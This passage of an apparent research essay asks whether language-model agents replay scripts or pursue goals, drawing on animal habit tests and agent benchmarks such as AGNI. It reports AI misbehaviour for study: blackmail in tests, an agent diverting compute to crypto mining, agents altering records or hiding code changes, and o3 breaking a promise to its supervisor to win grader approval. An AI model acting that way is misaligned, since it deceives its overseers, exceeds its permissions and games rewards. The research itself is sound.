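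According to LawZero, a model begins to acquire implicit agency in pretraining. People write about what they want, including not wanting to die, so a model that imitates their writing also learns to imitate their pursuit of goals. Reinforcement learning then strengthens this agency, because it rewards the model for acting as a coherent agent instead of reproducing the full variety of human text. LawZero sees the result in the blackmail experiments and in an incident at Alibaba, where an agent diverted computing power to mining cryptocurrency.

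Marks and colleagues would agree with much of this, but they disagree with LawZero about the remedy. If the goals belong to a character, developers can try to improve the character, for example by adding stories about admirable AIs to the training text. LawZero thinks developers cannot reliably suppress a drive that training has built in so deeply. Its alternative, Scientist AI, would learn to estimate whether statements are true, without learning to please users or imitate people who pursue goals.

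Experiments by Kutasov and colleagues give some support to the first remedy. They trained a model on documents about the character Anthropic wants Claude to have, together with fictional stories about AIs that behave well. Blackmail fell from 65% to 19%, although the stories were not about blackmail. In another experiment, they trained on thousands of examples in which an assistant resisted temptations very similar to those in the tests, but misbehaviour fell only from 22% to 15%. It fell to about 3% when the assistant in the examples also explained the values behind its choice. The character view can explain this difference, because a person's reasons reveal more about their character than a single good deed does.

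Every Claude model since October 2025 has scored zero on the blackmail test, according to The Next Web (2026), but a good score on one test does not mean that the whole character is good. Claude Sonnet 4.5, which had been trained on similar scenarios, almost never blackmailed anyone, yet it misbehaved more often than Claude Opus 4.5 in situations far from its training. Later case studies by Anthropic describe agents that altered records or hid a code change. LawZero may therefore be right that fixing particular behaviours is not enough, though this does not show that every attempt to change the character will fail.

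LawZero's term also covers goals that the character view does not. A goal that nobody designed could belong to the Assistant character, or it could come from reward training and belong to no character. Better stories might change the first kind of goal, but there is much less reason to expect them to change the second.

### Two objections

More training on rewards may change the character so much that calling it a character explains little. A system that learns chess with no human games to imitate still pursues checkmate, so reward training can produce goals that do not come from text. In the discussion of the persona selection model, one participant quoted *AI 2027*, a scenario about the near future in which training for results gradually teaches an honest assistant that a lie is acceptable if the task requires it. Later in the scenario, useful subgoals such as acquiring resources become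 goals in themselves. The participant thought the distinction between model and character would break down during this process. *I'm Bearish On Personas For ASI Safety* likewise argues that persona theory is an incomplete account of how AI behaves now and will behave in future.

Marks and colleagues reply that training tends to reuse what a model already has, and that a model able to imitate many kinds of people with many different goals has most of what an assistant needs. They compare this to evolution, which turned the same forelimb into a wing, a flipper and a hand. The comparison also helps the critics, since we can infer little about the original limb from a flipper. Marks and colleagues accept that much more reward training could weaken their account. Post-training grew during 2025, but they had not noticed the account becoming a worse guide to behaviour that year.

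The other objection is that the view can explain anything. Human-like behaviour counts as evidence for a character, but when a model makes a mistake that no person would make, such as saying that 9.11 is larger than 9.9, Marks and colleagues attribute it to a poor performance of the character. A critic in the same discussion said that the experiments with insecure code could have supported the view even if the model had stayed harmless, because most people who write insecure code are careless, not malicious.

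Marks and colleagues answer that the trained model should be compared with the same model before training. Malice makes unrequested security holes more likely, so training on them should raise the probability of malice, whatever it was before. In the invented example above, the probability of carelessness also rises, but that does not stop malice from becoming more probable. This is a good answer for insecure code, but only because most people would agree beforehand about what such code suggests about its author.

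For less obvious cases, researchers need to describe the character before testing that description. The coin experiment came close to this. Anthropic had already measured which tasks Claude Sonnet 4.5 preferred, and those preferences predicted which side of the coin it would write. If the researchers had inferred the preferences from the coin results, those results could not have tested the prediction.

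### What the view predicts for new situations

No text describes what Ana's assistant should do when a calendar blocks new events but allows it to copy old ones. On the character view, the model's abilities determine whether the assistant discovers this workaround, but how it uses the workaround depends on the character. A conscientious assistant would tell Ana what it had done. If the only free room belonged to a colleague's meeting, it would ask before cancelling anything, even if nobody had told it to. Traits that researchers measure in familiar tasks should therefore predict an agent's choices in unfamiliar ones better than they predict its success.

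The agent should also interpret a new situation as the nearest kind of story it knows. Suppose the Cedar room is closed. In one version of the emails, the closure appears in a routine notice about repairs. In another, there are hints that somebody is trying to keep Ana and Ben apart. The available rooms, permissions and instructions are the same in both. A planner whose only goal is for the meeting to happen should act the same way in both versions. If the character view is right, the agent should be more suspicious and secretive in the second, and perhaps take more drastic steps.

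On this view, if post-training has left the character vague, the agent should fall back on what people have written about similar characters. Claude's safety training in conversations did not fully carry over when it acted as an agent with tools, and an agent's training might also fail to carry over fully to an entirely new role. A fuller account of the character's values should help more than additional examples of correct actions in the old role.

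The view is least certain to hold in settings unlike anything people write about. Marks and colleagues mention agents that read industrial sensors or run hundreds of factories at once. If developers train an agent in such a setting for long enough on rewards alone, it may develop goals that no character in its training text had. Researchers could look for such goals by giving the agent different names, roles and stories while keeping its instructions the same. If the agent pursued the same unrequested outcome under every character, and that outcome matched what training had rewarded, the character would explain very little of its behaviour.

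## Tests that tell a script from a goal

A rat that presses a lever for food, like an assistant that books meetings, may be pursuing a goal or following a script. The rat may press because it wants the food and has learned that pressing brings it, or because the sight of the lever triggers a movement that was rewarded before. Psychologists call the first a goal-directed action and the second a habit. According to *Context, attention, and the switch between habit and goal-direction in behavior*, animals perform goal-directed actions with the goal in memory and habits more automatically, and repetition can turn an action into a habit.

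A habit ties one response to one cue, while a script holds a sequence of steps. But an agent that takes each step of a script only because the previous step has just happened is acting from habit, so the tests that psychologists devised for rats can serve as models for tests of agents.

### Making the outcome worthless

The best-known test is outcome devaluation. *A thalamocortical circuit for updating action-outcome associations* describes a version in which rats learn two actions, one that earns grain pellets and one that earns sucrose pellets. The day after training ends, each rat spends an hour with 15 grams of one food, so that it eats its fill and loses interest in it. The rat then returns to the training cage for ten minutes, where it can perform both actions but neither earns anything.

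A rat that acts to get the food should now do less of the action that used to earn the food it has just eaten. A rat acting from habit should perform both actions as before. The second action is a control, because a rat that was tired or full would do less of both. The researchers later repeat the test with the other food. They also offer the rats both foods afterwards, to check that eating one had made the rats want it less.

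The rat has to be tested without rewards. If pressing still delivered the unwanted food, the rat could learn during the test to stop pressing, and even a habit would fade. Without rewards, the rat can choose correctly only by combining what it learned about which action produces which food with what it separately learned about how much it now wants that food.

Animals usually pass the devaluation test after moderate training and often fail it after extensive training, according to the review *Predictive representations* (Carvalho, Tomov and colleagues, 2024). In *Goal-directed actions and habits in head-fixed mice*, for example, mice with limited training pressed less after drinking their fill of the flavour they had been earning than after drinking their fill of another. *Navigation through the complex world* (2023) reports that actions stayed sensitive to devaluation when researchers disrupted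 the dorsolateral striatum, so habits seem to depend partly on that brain region.

Extended practice does not reliably produce habits in people. *When Can an AI Agent Serve as a Model of Human Psychopathology?* (Schulz and Scheuber, 2026) cites five failed attempts to create habits in healthy people by training them far longer than they needed to learn the task.

Ana's note that she and Ben have settled everything by phone devalues the meeting in the same way. The rat experiments suggest adding a control, in which Ana has also asked the assistant to order lunch for a different group. An agent that pursues goals should drop the meeting but still order the lunch, while one that drops both has only become cautious.

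### Breaking the link between action and outcome

Contingency degradation leaves the food as attractive as ever but makes the action unnecessary. Suppose that a rat which presses the lever in a given second has a 10% chance of a pellet, and a rat which doesn't press has none. The experimenter then starts to deliver pellets in the other seconds too, also with a 10% chance. Food still follows pressing as often as before, but pressing no longer makes food more likely:

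P(food | press) − P(food | no press) = 0.1 − 0.1 = 0

A goal-directed rat should press less, because it gets the same food without pressing. A rat that presses out of habit may keep pressing, because it still sometimes gets food just afterward.

*The Effects of Methylphenidate on Goal-directed Behavior in a Rat Model* reports a test in which rats chose between two levers after one had lost its link to food. Neither lever gave food during the test. The 17 rats from an ordinary comparison strain pressed the lever that had kept its link more often. The 11 rats from a strain that researchers use to study attention deficit hyperactivity disorder showed no preference, despite the same training.

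In Ana's office, the equivalent would be new software that creates her weekly meeting with Ben every Monday. If the assistant also keeps creating the meeting, one still appears after each of its calls, and nothing in the replies shows that the call was unnecessary. An agent that checked whether the meeting depended on its own action would stop creating it, and Ana wouldn't get duplicates.

### The two-step task

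Devaluation tests need a separate phase in which the outcome loses its value. Daw, Gershman and colleagues (2011), in *Model-based influences on humans’ choices and striatal prediction errors*, designed a task that tests for planning in every choice. As *Model-Free RL or Action Sequences?* describes it, a participant first chooses left or right. Left usually leads to a green screen and right to a yellow one, but sometimes this is reversed. On either screen the participant chooses again and may receive a reward. The chances of reward drift over time, so the participant has to keep learning.

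Suppose that each first choice leads to its usual screen 70% of the time. A participant chooses left, lands on yellow, the less likely screen, and wins. Someone who repeats winning choices will choose left again. Someone who uses the structure of the task will choose right, because right leads to yellow 70% of the time and left only 30%. Researchers call the first strategy "model-free" and the second "model-based". Daw and colleagues found that both strategies influenced people's choices. Relying on repetition may have been sensible, since *Conflict and competition between model-based and model-free control* notes that the original task gave people little incentive to do otherwise.

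Researchers have given this task to language models as text. *Using cognitive psychology to understand GPT-3* (2022) concluded that GPT-3, a model from 2020, took a model-based approach, and *CogBench* (2024) included the task in a larger set of psychological tests. Those models are long out of date, and the result was always hard to interpret because psychologists had already published many descriptions of the task and of how people solve it.

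*Learning to reinforcement learn* (2016) describes a neural network trained with a purely model-free method. Its choices were nevertheless model-based by the usual analysis. Choices that fit a task's structure therefore don't prove that an agent looks ahead, because training can build a suitable response to that structure into the network.

### Passing the test without planning

An agent can pass some devaluation tests by storing where its actions end up. Instead of storing how good each starting point is, it stores how often it expects to reach each later state from there. This store is called the successor representation. To value a starting point *s*, the agent multiplies each stored expectation *M* by the present reward *R* in that later state and adds up the results:

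V(s) = Σ M(s, s′) × R(s′)

Carvalho and colleagues illustrate this with an experiment on people. Participants first learned that state 1 leads through state 3 to state 5, which pays $10, and that state 2 leads through state 4 to state 6, which pays $1, so they preferred to start at state 1. In the next phase they saw only the later parts of the routes. For some participants the payments had swapped, so state 5 paid $1 and state 6 paid $10. For others the connections had swapped, so state 3 led to state 6 and state 4 led to state 5. In both cases, starting at state 2 was now better.

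An agent with a successor representation has stored "1 ends at 5" and "2 ends at 6". If the payments swap, it looks up the new amounts, values state 1 at $1 and state 2 at $10, and chooses correctly. If the connections swap, its stored destinations are wrong, and it keeps valuing state 1 at $10 until it travels the whole route again.

| What the agent relies on | Choice after the payments swap | Choice after the connections swap |
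|---|---|---|
| Stored value of each start | Wrong | Wrong |
| Stored destination of each start | Right | Wrong |
| Planning through each step | Right | Right |

People adapted to both changes but did significantly better when the payments swapped, which suggests that they plan and also use stored destinations. *Predictive representations can link model-based reinforcement learning to model-free mechanisms* argues that choices that look planned can come from simpler computations that use stored destinations.

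This limits what devaluation can show. A rat that stops pressing may know only that pressing leads to sucrose and that it no longer wants sucrose. The small models that learned paths through a graph had a suitable next step for each target, so they too would change course if switched to another target they had practised. In both cases the outcome controls the action, which is more than a script allows. But a goal, as defined here, also requires actions to change when they stop leading to the outcome, so a full test must also change which actions lead there.

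### The devaluation test for agents

Schulz and Scheuber have designed a devaluation test for AI agents. They are interested in compulsive behaviour in people, which may come from weak control by goals or from overly strong habits, but their design can also be used to test whether an agent is following a script or pursuing a goal.

1. Train an agent with rewards to give certain responses to certain cues. Train one copy briefly and an identical copy for much longer.
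2. Make the outcome worthless. Either set its reward to zero in a separate phase without saying so, or tell the agent that the outcome no longer has any value.
3. Test both copies without feedback, so that they cannot learn from the test itself, and see whether they still give the response.
4. Check whether the agent knows which response earns which outcome.

If habit causes the continued responding, only the copy with long training should keep responding, and it should still be able to report what the response used to produce. If control by the goal is weak, both copies should keep responding, and their knowledge of the outcomes should be poor. On the replay view, we would also expect the habit pattern in an agent drilled on one kind of task.

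A test may give different results depending on whether the agent is told that the reward has changed. Schulz and Scheuber describe an experiment in which people learned to fear a face by receiving shocks, by watching somebody else receive them, or by being told that shocks would follow. All three groups reacted to the face when they could see it. When it appeared too briefly for them to notice, the people who had only been told about the shocks no longer reacted. Similarly, an agent might stop pursuing an outcome when told it is worthless, but keep pursuing it when it has to learn this from experience.

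As of early December 2026, nobody appears to have published this experiment on a language model agent, though Schulz and Scheuber propose it. The nearest result is in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, by Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) at OpenAI and Apollo Research, an organisation that tests AI models for deceptive behaviour. They changed what a model believed would be rewarded by its grader, the program that scores its answers during training. To do this, they further trained two copies of the same model on thousands of invented memos, articles and transcripts. In one copy's documents, the grader rewarded finishing the task at all costs, while OpenAI's leadership wanted honesty. The other copy's documents swapped these preferences. Neither set described how AI models behave, so the copies had no behaviour to imitate.

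Each copy then had to promise a supervisor not to use a file-editing tool that it needed for its coding task. The researchers tested two versions of OpenAI's o3, saved at different points in a training run that included no safety training. The later version broke its promise 87% of the time when it believed the grader rewarded finishing the task, and 9% of the time when it believed the grader rewarded honesty. The figures for the earlier version were 40% and 24%.

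A fixed sequence of actions would not depend so heavily on a belief about rewards. The later version therefore behaved like a rat that passes the devaluation test, although it sought the grader's approval rather than what its supervisor wanted. The experiment differs from devaluation because it moved the reward from one behaviour to its opposite instead of making an outcome worthless. The documents also seem to have made honesty more prominent in general, so it is better to compare the two conditions with each other than with the model's original behaviour.

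*Prior Action Control Causally Alters Language-Model Plasticity* (2026), a preprint by Schulz and Scheuber, describes an experiment related to contingency degradation. In each pair of copies of a language model, one copy earned a reward 90% of the time for one particular sequence of answers and 10% of the time for any other. The second copy received the same rewards as the first, whatever it answered. Schulz and Scheuber report that in all sixteen pairs, the copy whose rewards depended on its answers later learned a new task faster. This shows that training can leave a trace in a model of whether its actions mattered, but not whether the model stops a trained action once it no longer affects the reward.

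In another experiment, people and models worked toward goals and could switch when a different one became the better option. *Language Model Goal Selection Differs from Humans' in a Self-Directed Learning Task* (2026) reports that Claude Sonnet 4.5 switched in only 10 of 40 runs, and only once in each of those. GPT-5 was also more persistent than people on average, while Gemini 2.5 Pro was less persistent. Sticking with a goal that has become the worse choice looks like habit, but an agent that thinks it should finish what it started would do the same.

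### When other models can predict the result

Suppose the agent with long training kept responding in the devaluation experiment. Textbooks describe this result in rats, and language models are trained on those textbooks. The agent might therefore reproduce the behavior they describe without having anything like a habit.

Schulz and Scheuber propose a forecast to address this possibility. Before the experiment, the researchers show its materials to at least two language models from other developers and explain what they will measure. These models predict the result for a person and for a language model, under several wordings. The researchers decide how close a prediction must be to count as correct, then run the experiment and compare the results with the predictions.

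One test used a 2025 study in which GPT-4 answered a clinical anxiety questionnaire. Its score rose after it read stories about traumatic events and fell partway back after it read a relaxation exercise. The researchers attributed the fall to the exercise. But three models from other developers, when asked how a person would score, predicted both changes and their approximate size. All three said they did not know the study.

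Such a match has two possible explanations. GPT-4 may have entered a state that works like anxiety, or it may have continued the text as published writing makes likely. Both would produce the same scores, so the scores are not evidence that the state was present or absent.

A result that the forecasts miss is more interesting, if it recurs. When Schulz and Scheuber repeated the experiment on newer models, Claude Sonnet 4.5's score fell further after the relaxation texts than any forecast. They treat this as a reason to examine the model's internals, not as evidence that it had relaxed.

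The forecast works when outsiders can read what the model reads. If training has changed the model itself, Schulz and Scheuber suggest a "told copy", an untrained copy that receives the training history as text. If the told copy behaves the same way, a description was enough to produce that behavior. They reviewed 43 published studies, and none of those with a text-trained model used either check.

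Forecasts would probably predict the habit pattern in a devaluation experiment, so the agent's behaviour alone might reveal little about whether it follows a script or pursues a goal. Silencing the part of the network that links cues directly to responses may be a more reliable test. If the action then stops, habit was driving it, and the agent's text input cannot explain the change, because it stayed the same. The test only works if habits and goals depend on separate parts of the agent. *A Unified Theory of Dual-Process Control* (2022) describes such agents, and removing one network made their choices in the two-step task less model-based. Nobody knows whether large language models have this separation.

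The forecast is a strict test, perhaps too strict for telling scripts from goals. A forecaster can predict that a sensible agent will drop a pointless meeting because dropping it is sensible, even if no text describes such a case. The prediction would also come true for an agent that plans, so applying the rule would mean discarding good evidence of planning. Schulz and Scheuber accept this kind of error because they want to avoid false claims about human psychology. For agents at work, it matters more whether the action stops in many unfamiliar cases than whether the process behind it resembles a human one.

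### Comparing an agent with its own abilities

An agent can also fail to pursue a goal by making too little effort. Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, measure how far a model uses the abilities it has toward the goal it was given:

goal-directedness = (actual − random) / (achievable − random)

"Actual" is the agent's average performance, "random" is the average from choosing actions at random, and "achievable" is what the agent could manage by making full use of its abilities. Suppose the task is to build the tallest possible tower from two blocks. Random choices average 15.0 cm, the agent averages 16.2 cm, and its abilities would allow 17.0 cm. Its score is (16.2 − 15.0) / (17.0 − 15.0) = 1.2 / 2.0 = 0.6. A less skilled agent that averaged 16.2 cm would score 1 if that were the most it could achieve. The measure separates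 effort from skill, whereas the adaptation gap compares an agent's success before and after a change.

The hard part is finding out what an agent could achieve. Everitt and colleagues used blocks between 5 and 10 cm high and gave the agent a measuring tool with random errors. The agent knew it could measure a block repeatedly to get a better estimate. In a separate test, they asked the agent only to estimate the height of one block and recorded its mistakes. They then simulated an agent that made mistakes of the same size and always built a tower from the two blocks with the highest estimates. They used the average height of the simulated towers as the result the agent could achieve.

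There were three more tasks. In one, the agent knew the blocks' heights and had to divide the blocks into two towers as close in height as possible. In another, it also had to build the towers, while 20% of its actions went wrong at random and irrelevant Wikipedia passages sometimes appeared. The last task combined everything, including measuring the blocks. The researchers tested eight models: Gemini 1.5 Flash, 1.5 Pro and 2.0 Flash from Google; GPT-3.5 Turbo, GPT-4 Turbo and GPT-4o from OpenAI; and Claude 3.5 Haiku and 3.7 Sonnet from Anthropic.

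Every model measured each block fewer times when measuring was only the first step of a larger task. Most then built worse towers than they were able to. Gemini 1.5 Pro measured each block once and wrote that it should probably take more measurements, then added "for now, I'll proceed". Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash scored closest to the maximum. Urging Gemini 2.0 Flash to "really go for it" improved its towers somewhat, and telling it that its answer didn't matter made them worse.

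A script with one scene for measuring and another for building would produce this pattern, since the agent would move on once it had measured each block. A goal that the prompt didn't mention would also produce it. For example, as Everitt and colleagues point out, developers may have trained the models to keep answers short and finish quickly. The effect of encouragement fits the character view, because a planner that already had the goal would not need to be encouraged. A high score would be just as hard to interpret, since a good enough script can make full use of an agent's abilities.

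The scores are out of date because all eight models are well over a year old. The researchers also could not test reasoning models properly because they often invented the environment's replies. Comparing a model's performance on a task alone and within a larger task is still useful, because it prevents a lack of ability from being mistaken for a lack of effort. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) addresses the same confusion by also examining a model's internal activity.

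### What an agent says it would do

Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young (2026) argue in *Questionnaire Responses Do Not Capture the Safety of AI Agents* that a model's answers about what it would do in a described situation are a poor guide to how an agent built on the same model would act. Asking for such answers would be much easier than testing the agent, but the paper gives four reasons not to rely on them.

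A model answering a questionnaire might be told that it will be replaced tomorrow, that it could copy itself, and that it must now decide. A working agent would find the replacement mentioned in one cheerful email among lunch plans, a fire safety policy and a list of files, and would have to notice that it mattered. The agent can also combine many small actions instead of picking from a list, and it can adjust each action after seeing the result of the last. The harness also changes how the model reasons, for instance by adding memory and instructions to plan.

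The evidence that these differences matter is still limited, and Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young call the question open. Models often change their answers when only the wording of a question changes, so at least some of their predictions about themselves must be wrong. Several studies found that models acting as agents carried out harmful requests that they refused in conversation. In another case, standard post-training made a badly behaved model safe in conversation but not when it used tools for tasks.

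One contrary result comes from *Technical Report* (2025), in which agents managed simulated investments and then had to say what their goal was. Their answers generally matched what they had done. But they gave them at the end of the simulation, when they could base them on their past actions. That is easier than predicting what they would do in a new situation.

Asking Ana's assistant "Would you book a meeting that nobody wants?" mainly tests whether the model knows the right answer. To test whether it would act on that knowledge, an experimenter has to leave the note among the other messages and let the assistant work.

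### What each view predicts

The predictions below assume that the agent can find out about the change and has not learned a response to that particular change.

| Test | If agents replay scripts | If agents plan toward goals | If agents act out a character |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Outcome devaluation:** nobody wants the result any more, but every step still works | The agent carries on, especially after long training | It stops this task and continues with others that are still worth doing | A conscientious character stops or asks, and a different role or story can change the response |
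| **Contingency degradation:** the result now comes about without the agent | It carries on | It stops if acting has any cost | A dutiful character may carry on because somebody asked it to |
| **Two-step task:** an unusual route leads to a reward | It repeats its first choice | It makes the choice that usually leads back to the reward | Like a planner, as far as the model's abilities allow |
| **Changed route:** a familiar action now leads somewhere else | It repeats the familiar action | It works out which action now leads to the result | Like a planner, as far as the model's abilities allow |
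| **Goal-directedness score** | High where a learned routine fits, low where the task combines the same abilities in a new way | Close to 1 on any task the agent understands, if it has no competing goal | Depends on how diligent the character is, and shifts with encouragement or a new role |
| **Description compared with action** | Answer and action can differ, because each follows its own routine | They agree if the agent has the same goal and information both times | They agree if the character stays the same, and differ if the tools or setting suggest another one |

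## What agents do when an assumption about their surroundings fails

Singh and colleagues studied what language model agents do when something they relied on stops working. The agents worked by typing commands into a terminal, on tasks ranging from file processing to machine learning. A change to the environment matters only if the agent's strategy depended on what changed, so the researchers started from the steps a successful agent had taken.

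Their method, AGNI (Assumption-Guided Novelty Injection), uses OpenAI's GPT-5.5, a model from April 2026, in every role. For the read-only folder, it would work as follows.

1. GPT-5.5 attempts the original task eight times. AGNI drops the task if every attempt fails.
2. GPT-5.5 then reads these attempts and lists what they took for granted, such as that the folder `/workspace` accepts new files.
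3. It proposes changes that would make one of these assumptions false, such as making the folder read-only. A change can affect what the agent observes, which tools it has, what it is allowed to do or how the machine responds.
4. It builds the changed environment and writes a solution for it, which might restore write permission and then save the file. The new solution has to pass the original grader, and the old one has to fail.
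5. GPT-5.5 attempts the changed task eight times without any hint about the change. AGNI keeps the task only if at least one attempt succeeds, every success deals with the change, and no attempt tries to cheat the grader.

The researchers also wrote a third version of each task, in which the instruction discloses the change but not what to do about it. Comparing an agent's success rate, *P*, on the three versions gives three measures:

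adaptation gap = *P*(original) − *P*(changed)

disclosure gain = *P*(disclosed) − *P*(changed)

recovery fraction = disclosure gain / adaptation gap

Suppose an agent succeeds at 80% of the original tasks, 50% of the changed ones and 71% of the disclosed ones. The gap is then 30 percentage points, the gain is 21 points, and the recovery fraction is 0.7.

### How far success falls

Singh and colleagues tested seven models in the same harness, with five attempts at each task. The tasks came from three collections: Endless Terminals (140 pairs of original and changed tasks), TB-Lite (118) and Terminal-Bench 2 (87). The table gives the percentage of attempts that succeeded, first on the original tasks and then on the changed ones.

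| Model | Endless Terminals | TB-Lite | Terminal-Bench 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 97.0 → 74.5 | 93.2 → 71.7 | 88.8 → 79.7 |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 94.5 → 61.9 | 65.0 → 39.5 | 75.9 → 46.6 |
| Kimi-2.6 | 92.7 → 74.7 | 83.6 → 58.3 | 73.8 → 61.4 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 89.4 → 74.2 | 70.2 → 49.3 | 66.0 → 54.0 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 78.6 → 29.4 | 52.7 → 17.6 | 28.0 → 13.3 |
| Grok-4.20 | 71.9 → 35.5 | 48.3 → 16.6 | 40.0 → 16.6 |
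| Mistral-Large-3 | 64.5 → 23.6 | 32.4 → 10.3 | 21.1 → 6.9 |
| **Average** | **84.1 → 53.4** | **63.6 → 37.6** | **56.2 → 39.8** |

Every model did worse on the changed tasks in all three collections. Success on the original tasks did not reliably predict success on the changed ones. On Endless Terminals, GPT-5.4-mini did slightly better than Kimi-2.6 before the change and 13 points worse after it. AGNI derived the changes from GPT-5.5's attempts, but they were relevant to other models too. Each model used the altered part of the machine in more than 90% of its attempts, and few successful attempts avoided it.

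An agent that could only replay the reference solution to each original task would score zero on the changed versions. GPT-5.5 succeeded in 72% to 80% of its attempts, so it can do more than replay those solutions. But it could still be following a script that includes fixes for common problems. People have asked about read-only folders and missing packages on support forums for decades, and a model could have learned the usual fixes there. An agent's actions after the first sign of trouble are therefore more informative than its final score.

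### From noticing to revising

Singh and colleagues had GPT-5.5 label each step of the agents' attempts on Endless Terminals. An agent *recognises* a change when it treats something as unexpected, *diagnoses* it when it identifies the cause well enough to guide a repair, and *revises* its strategy when it gets past the obstacle with a different method.

| Share of attempts that reached each stage | GPT-5.5 | Grok-4.20 |
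|---|---|---|
| Recognised the change | 80.6% | 80.0% |
| Diagnosed it | 78.5% | 55.3% |
| Revised the strategy | 77.5% | 47.1% |

Both models noticed the problem about equally often, but Grok-4.20 identified the cause much less often. When Grok revised its strategy after a diagnosis, it completed the task 64% of the time, compared with 20% when it revised without one. Part of this difference may be because changes that are easy to diagnose are also easy to fix.

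Grok also repeated a failed approach at least once in 41% of its attempts, compared with 10% for GPT-5.5. After a repeat, Grok's next step was another repeat 45% of the time. Script theory predicts such unrepaired steps. The repeats are better evidence than the diagnoses, because the judge found the diagnoses partly in the agents' written reasoning.

One TB-Lite task requires the agent to start a server in the background and register a model with it. Agents usually start the server with the `nohup` command, so AGNI intercepted that command with a script that refused to launch the server. In one attempt, GPT-5.4-mini read the error log, started the server without `nohup`, checked that it responded and finished the task. In another, it kept trying launch commands that included `nohup` and never got the server running. Whether an agent mostly follows a script or pursues the goal can therefore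 vary even between attempts at the same task.

Some changes produced no error message. In another task, the agent had to count the log file lines that contained words such as "ERROR". AGNI had stored the same text in a different encoding, so the usual search returned counts of zero. GPT-5.4-mini questioned the result, inspected the files and counted correctly. In one attempt, GPT-5.5, the stronger model, also found the zeros suspicious, but it repeated the same kind of search and reported that the words did not occur.

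More reasoning helped some models. Raising GPT-5.4-mini's reasoning effort from low to high increased its success on changed tasks from 41.5% to 61.9% and narrowed its gap from 44.0 to 32.6 points. Kimi-2.6 had its smallest gap at low effort and its highest success on changed tasks at medium effort.

### Is the changed task simply harder?

A lower score on changed tasks does not prove that an agent follows scripts, because changed tasks usually require more work. The agent has to run into the problem, find its cause and fix it. However, the extra work was often modest. The models that adapted best took only about two more turns on average.

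The disclosed version is a better check because the agent still has to deal with the read-only folder. On Endless Terminals, disclosure recovered 71.7% of the gap on average, and between 59.2% and 82.1% for individual models. Most of the loss therefore came from having to discover the change and its cause during the attempt, not from the difficulty of the repair.

The planning view predicts that correcting an agent's beliefs will help, but the replay view could also explain this result. People post sentences like "The folder is read-only" on support forums when asking for help, so the sentence could trigger a memorized fix. Distinguishing between the two explanations would require testing agents on changes whose fixes nobody has written about.

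The size of the gap also depends on how the researchers selected the tasks. AGNI includes only changes that break the original solution, though many changes in ordinary use probably don't. Singh and colleagues then used two less capable models to estimate difficulty, and sampled pairs with small, medium and large drops in success. The average gap describes this mixture, not how often an agent would fail in an office. The selection also favours GPT-5.5, since AGNI includes only changed tasks that GPT-5.5 had solved at least once. GPT-5.5, acting as a judge, gave 72% of the changes one of the two highest ratings for plausibility.

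### Training agents on changed surroundings

The researchers also trained Qwen3-8B, a small open model, with GRPO, a reinforcement learning method that compares several attempts at the same task and strengthens the better ones. They varied the training tasks but kept their number the same. These are the results on Endless Terminals tasks that the model had not trained on:

| Training | Original tasks | Changed tasks | Gap (points) |
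|---|---|---|---|
| None beyond the starting model | 36.3% | 7.1% | 29.2 |
| Ordinary tasks only | 56.9% | 11.1% | 45.8 |
| Half ordinary tasks, half changed versions of other tasks | 56.2% | 27.6% | 28.6 |
| Each task in both its original and changed version | 59.8% | 29.5% | 30.4 |

Ordinary training raised the model's success rate on both original and changed tasks but widened the gap between them from 29.2 to 45.8 percentage points. The wider gap mostly reflects higher success on the original tasks rather than greater rigidity, because the model's success rate on changed tasks was about a fifth of its rate on original tasks both before and after training. Including changed tasks in the training raised that proportion to about half.

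This improvement fits the planning view if the model learned to investigate failures in general, and the replay view if it learned repairs for the kinds of change that AGNI tends to make. The results on TB-Lite, which the researchers did not use for training, don't show which of these it learned. Success on TB-Lite's changed tasks rose from 2.7% with ordinary training to 5.0% with paired training. The gain is small, but TB-Lite is hard for such small models even when its tasks are unchanged.

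In a further experiment, the model had to label the purpose of each command as "execute", "inspect", "diagnose", "revise" or "verify". Training with these labels and the paired tasks raised success on changed tasks to 37.9%. The researchers then rewarded the model for trying new fixes when it followed a failure with a step labelled "diagnose" or "revise". The share of attempts in which the model diagnosed or revised soon after a failure rose from 31.5% to 88.2%, but success on changed tasks fell to 25.1%, and the share of commands that failed more than doubled. The model had apparently learned a routine of labelling steps as diagnosis and trying fixes, without getting better at finding the cause of a failure.

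### Finding another way

An agent that knows which step has failed may still be unable to find a replacement. Wang, Hager and colleagues (2025), in *Hell or High Water*, tested this with 830 questions about databases and 4,450 functions for answering them. Each question had at least two solutions that shared no functions, one using a single function and another combining several. When the agent called the first function it needed, the researchers could disable that function and tell the agent that it was unavailable and to try a different one.

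Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash answered 71.4% of the questions correctly when everything worked and 41.1% when it needed a backup plan. GPT-4o fell from 60.5% to 38.4%, and three open models lost between 39% and 45% of their original accuracy. In two families of open models, larger models answered more questions but did not cope noticeably better with the failure.

Since the researchers had created the functions for the test, the models could not have memorised which ones to combine. The error message also meant that the agents did not need to diagnose the problem. Their mistakes point to trouble finding the right function rather than a general inability to make a second plan. In 53% to 66% of the failed attempts, depending on the model, the agent never found the right function in its searches. When the researchers removed the search and gave Qwen 2.5 only the three functions relevant to a question,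 disabling one hardly reduced its accuracy. Accuracy fell further as they added irrelevant functions.

Wang, Hager and colleagues therefore provide better evidence that these agents were poor at searching for alternatives than that they were committed to a script. Qwen could change its plan when the alternative was visible, but was worse at recognising that no plan would work. When it could not answer the question with any of the functions it had, it tended to continue until it ran out of turns, whereas Llama 3.3 more often gave up.

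### Solutions that agents see and ignore

The opposite test keeps the usual method working but adds a much better one. In *Agents Explore but Agents Ignore*, Engländer, Althammer and colleagues (2026) placed complete solutions in the environments of three existing benchmarks. In Terminal-Bench and SWE-Bench Verified, a file called `solution.sh` was in the agent's working folder. In AppWorld, where agents manage simulated email, calendars and other apps, the help page listed a command that "returns the complete solution to this task".

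On Terminal-Bench, the three models came across the file in about 80% of attempts but opened, ran or otherwise referred to it in only 37% to 50%. The gap was largest on AppWorld, where the open model gpt-oss-120b saw the command's description in 97.5% of its attempts but used the command in only 0.5%, even though it solved only about 40% of the tasks without help.

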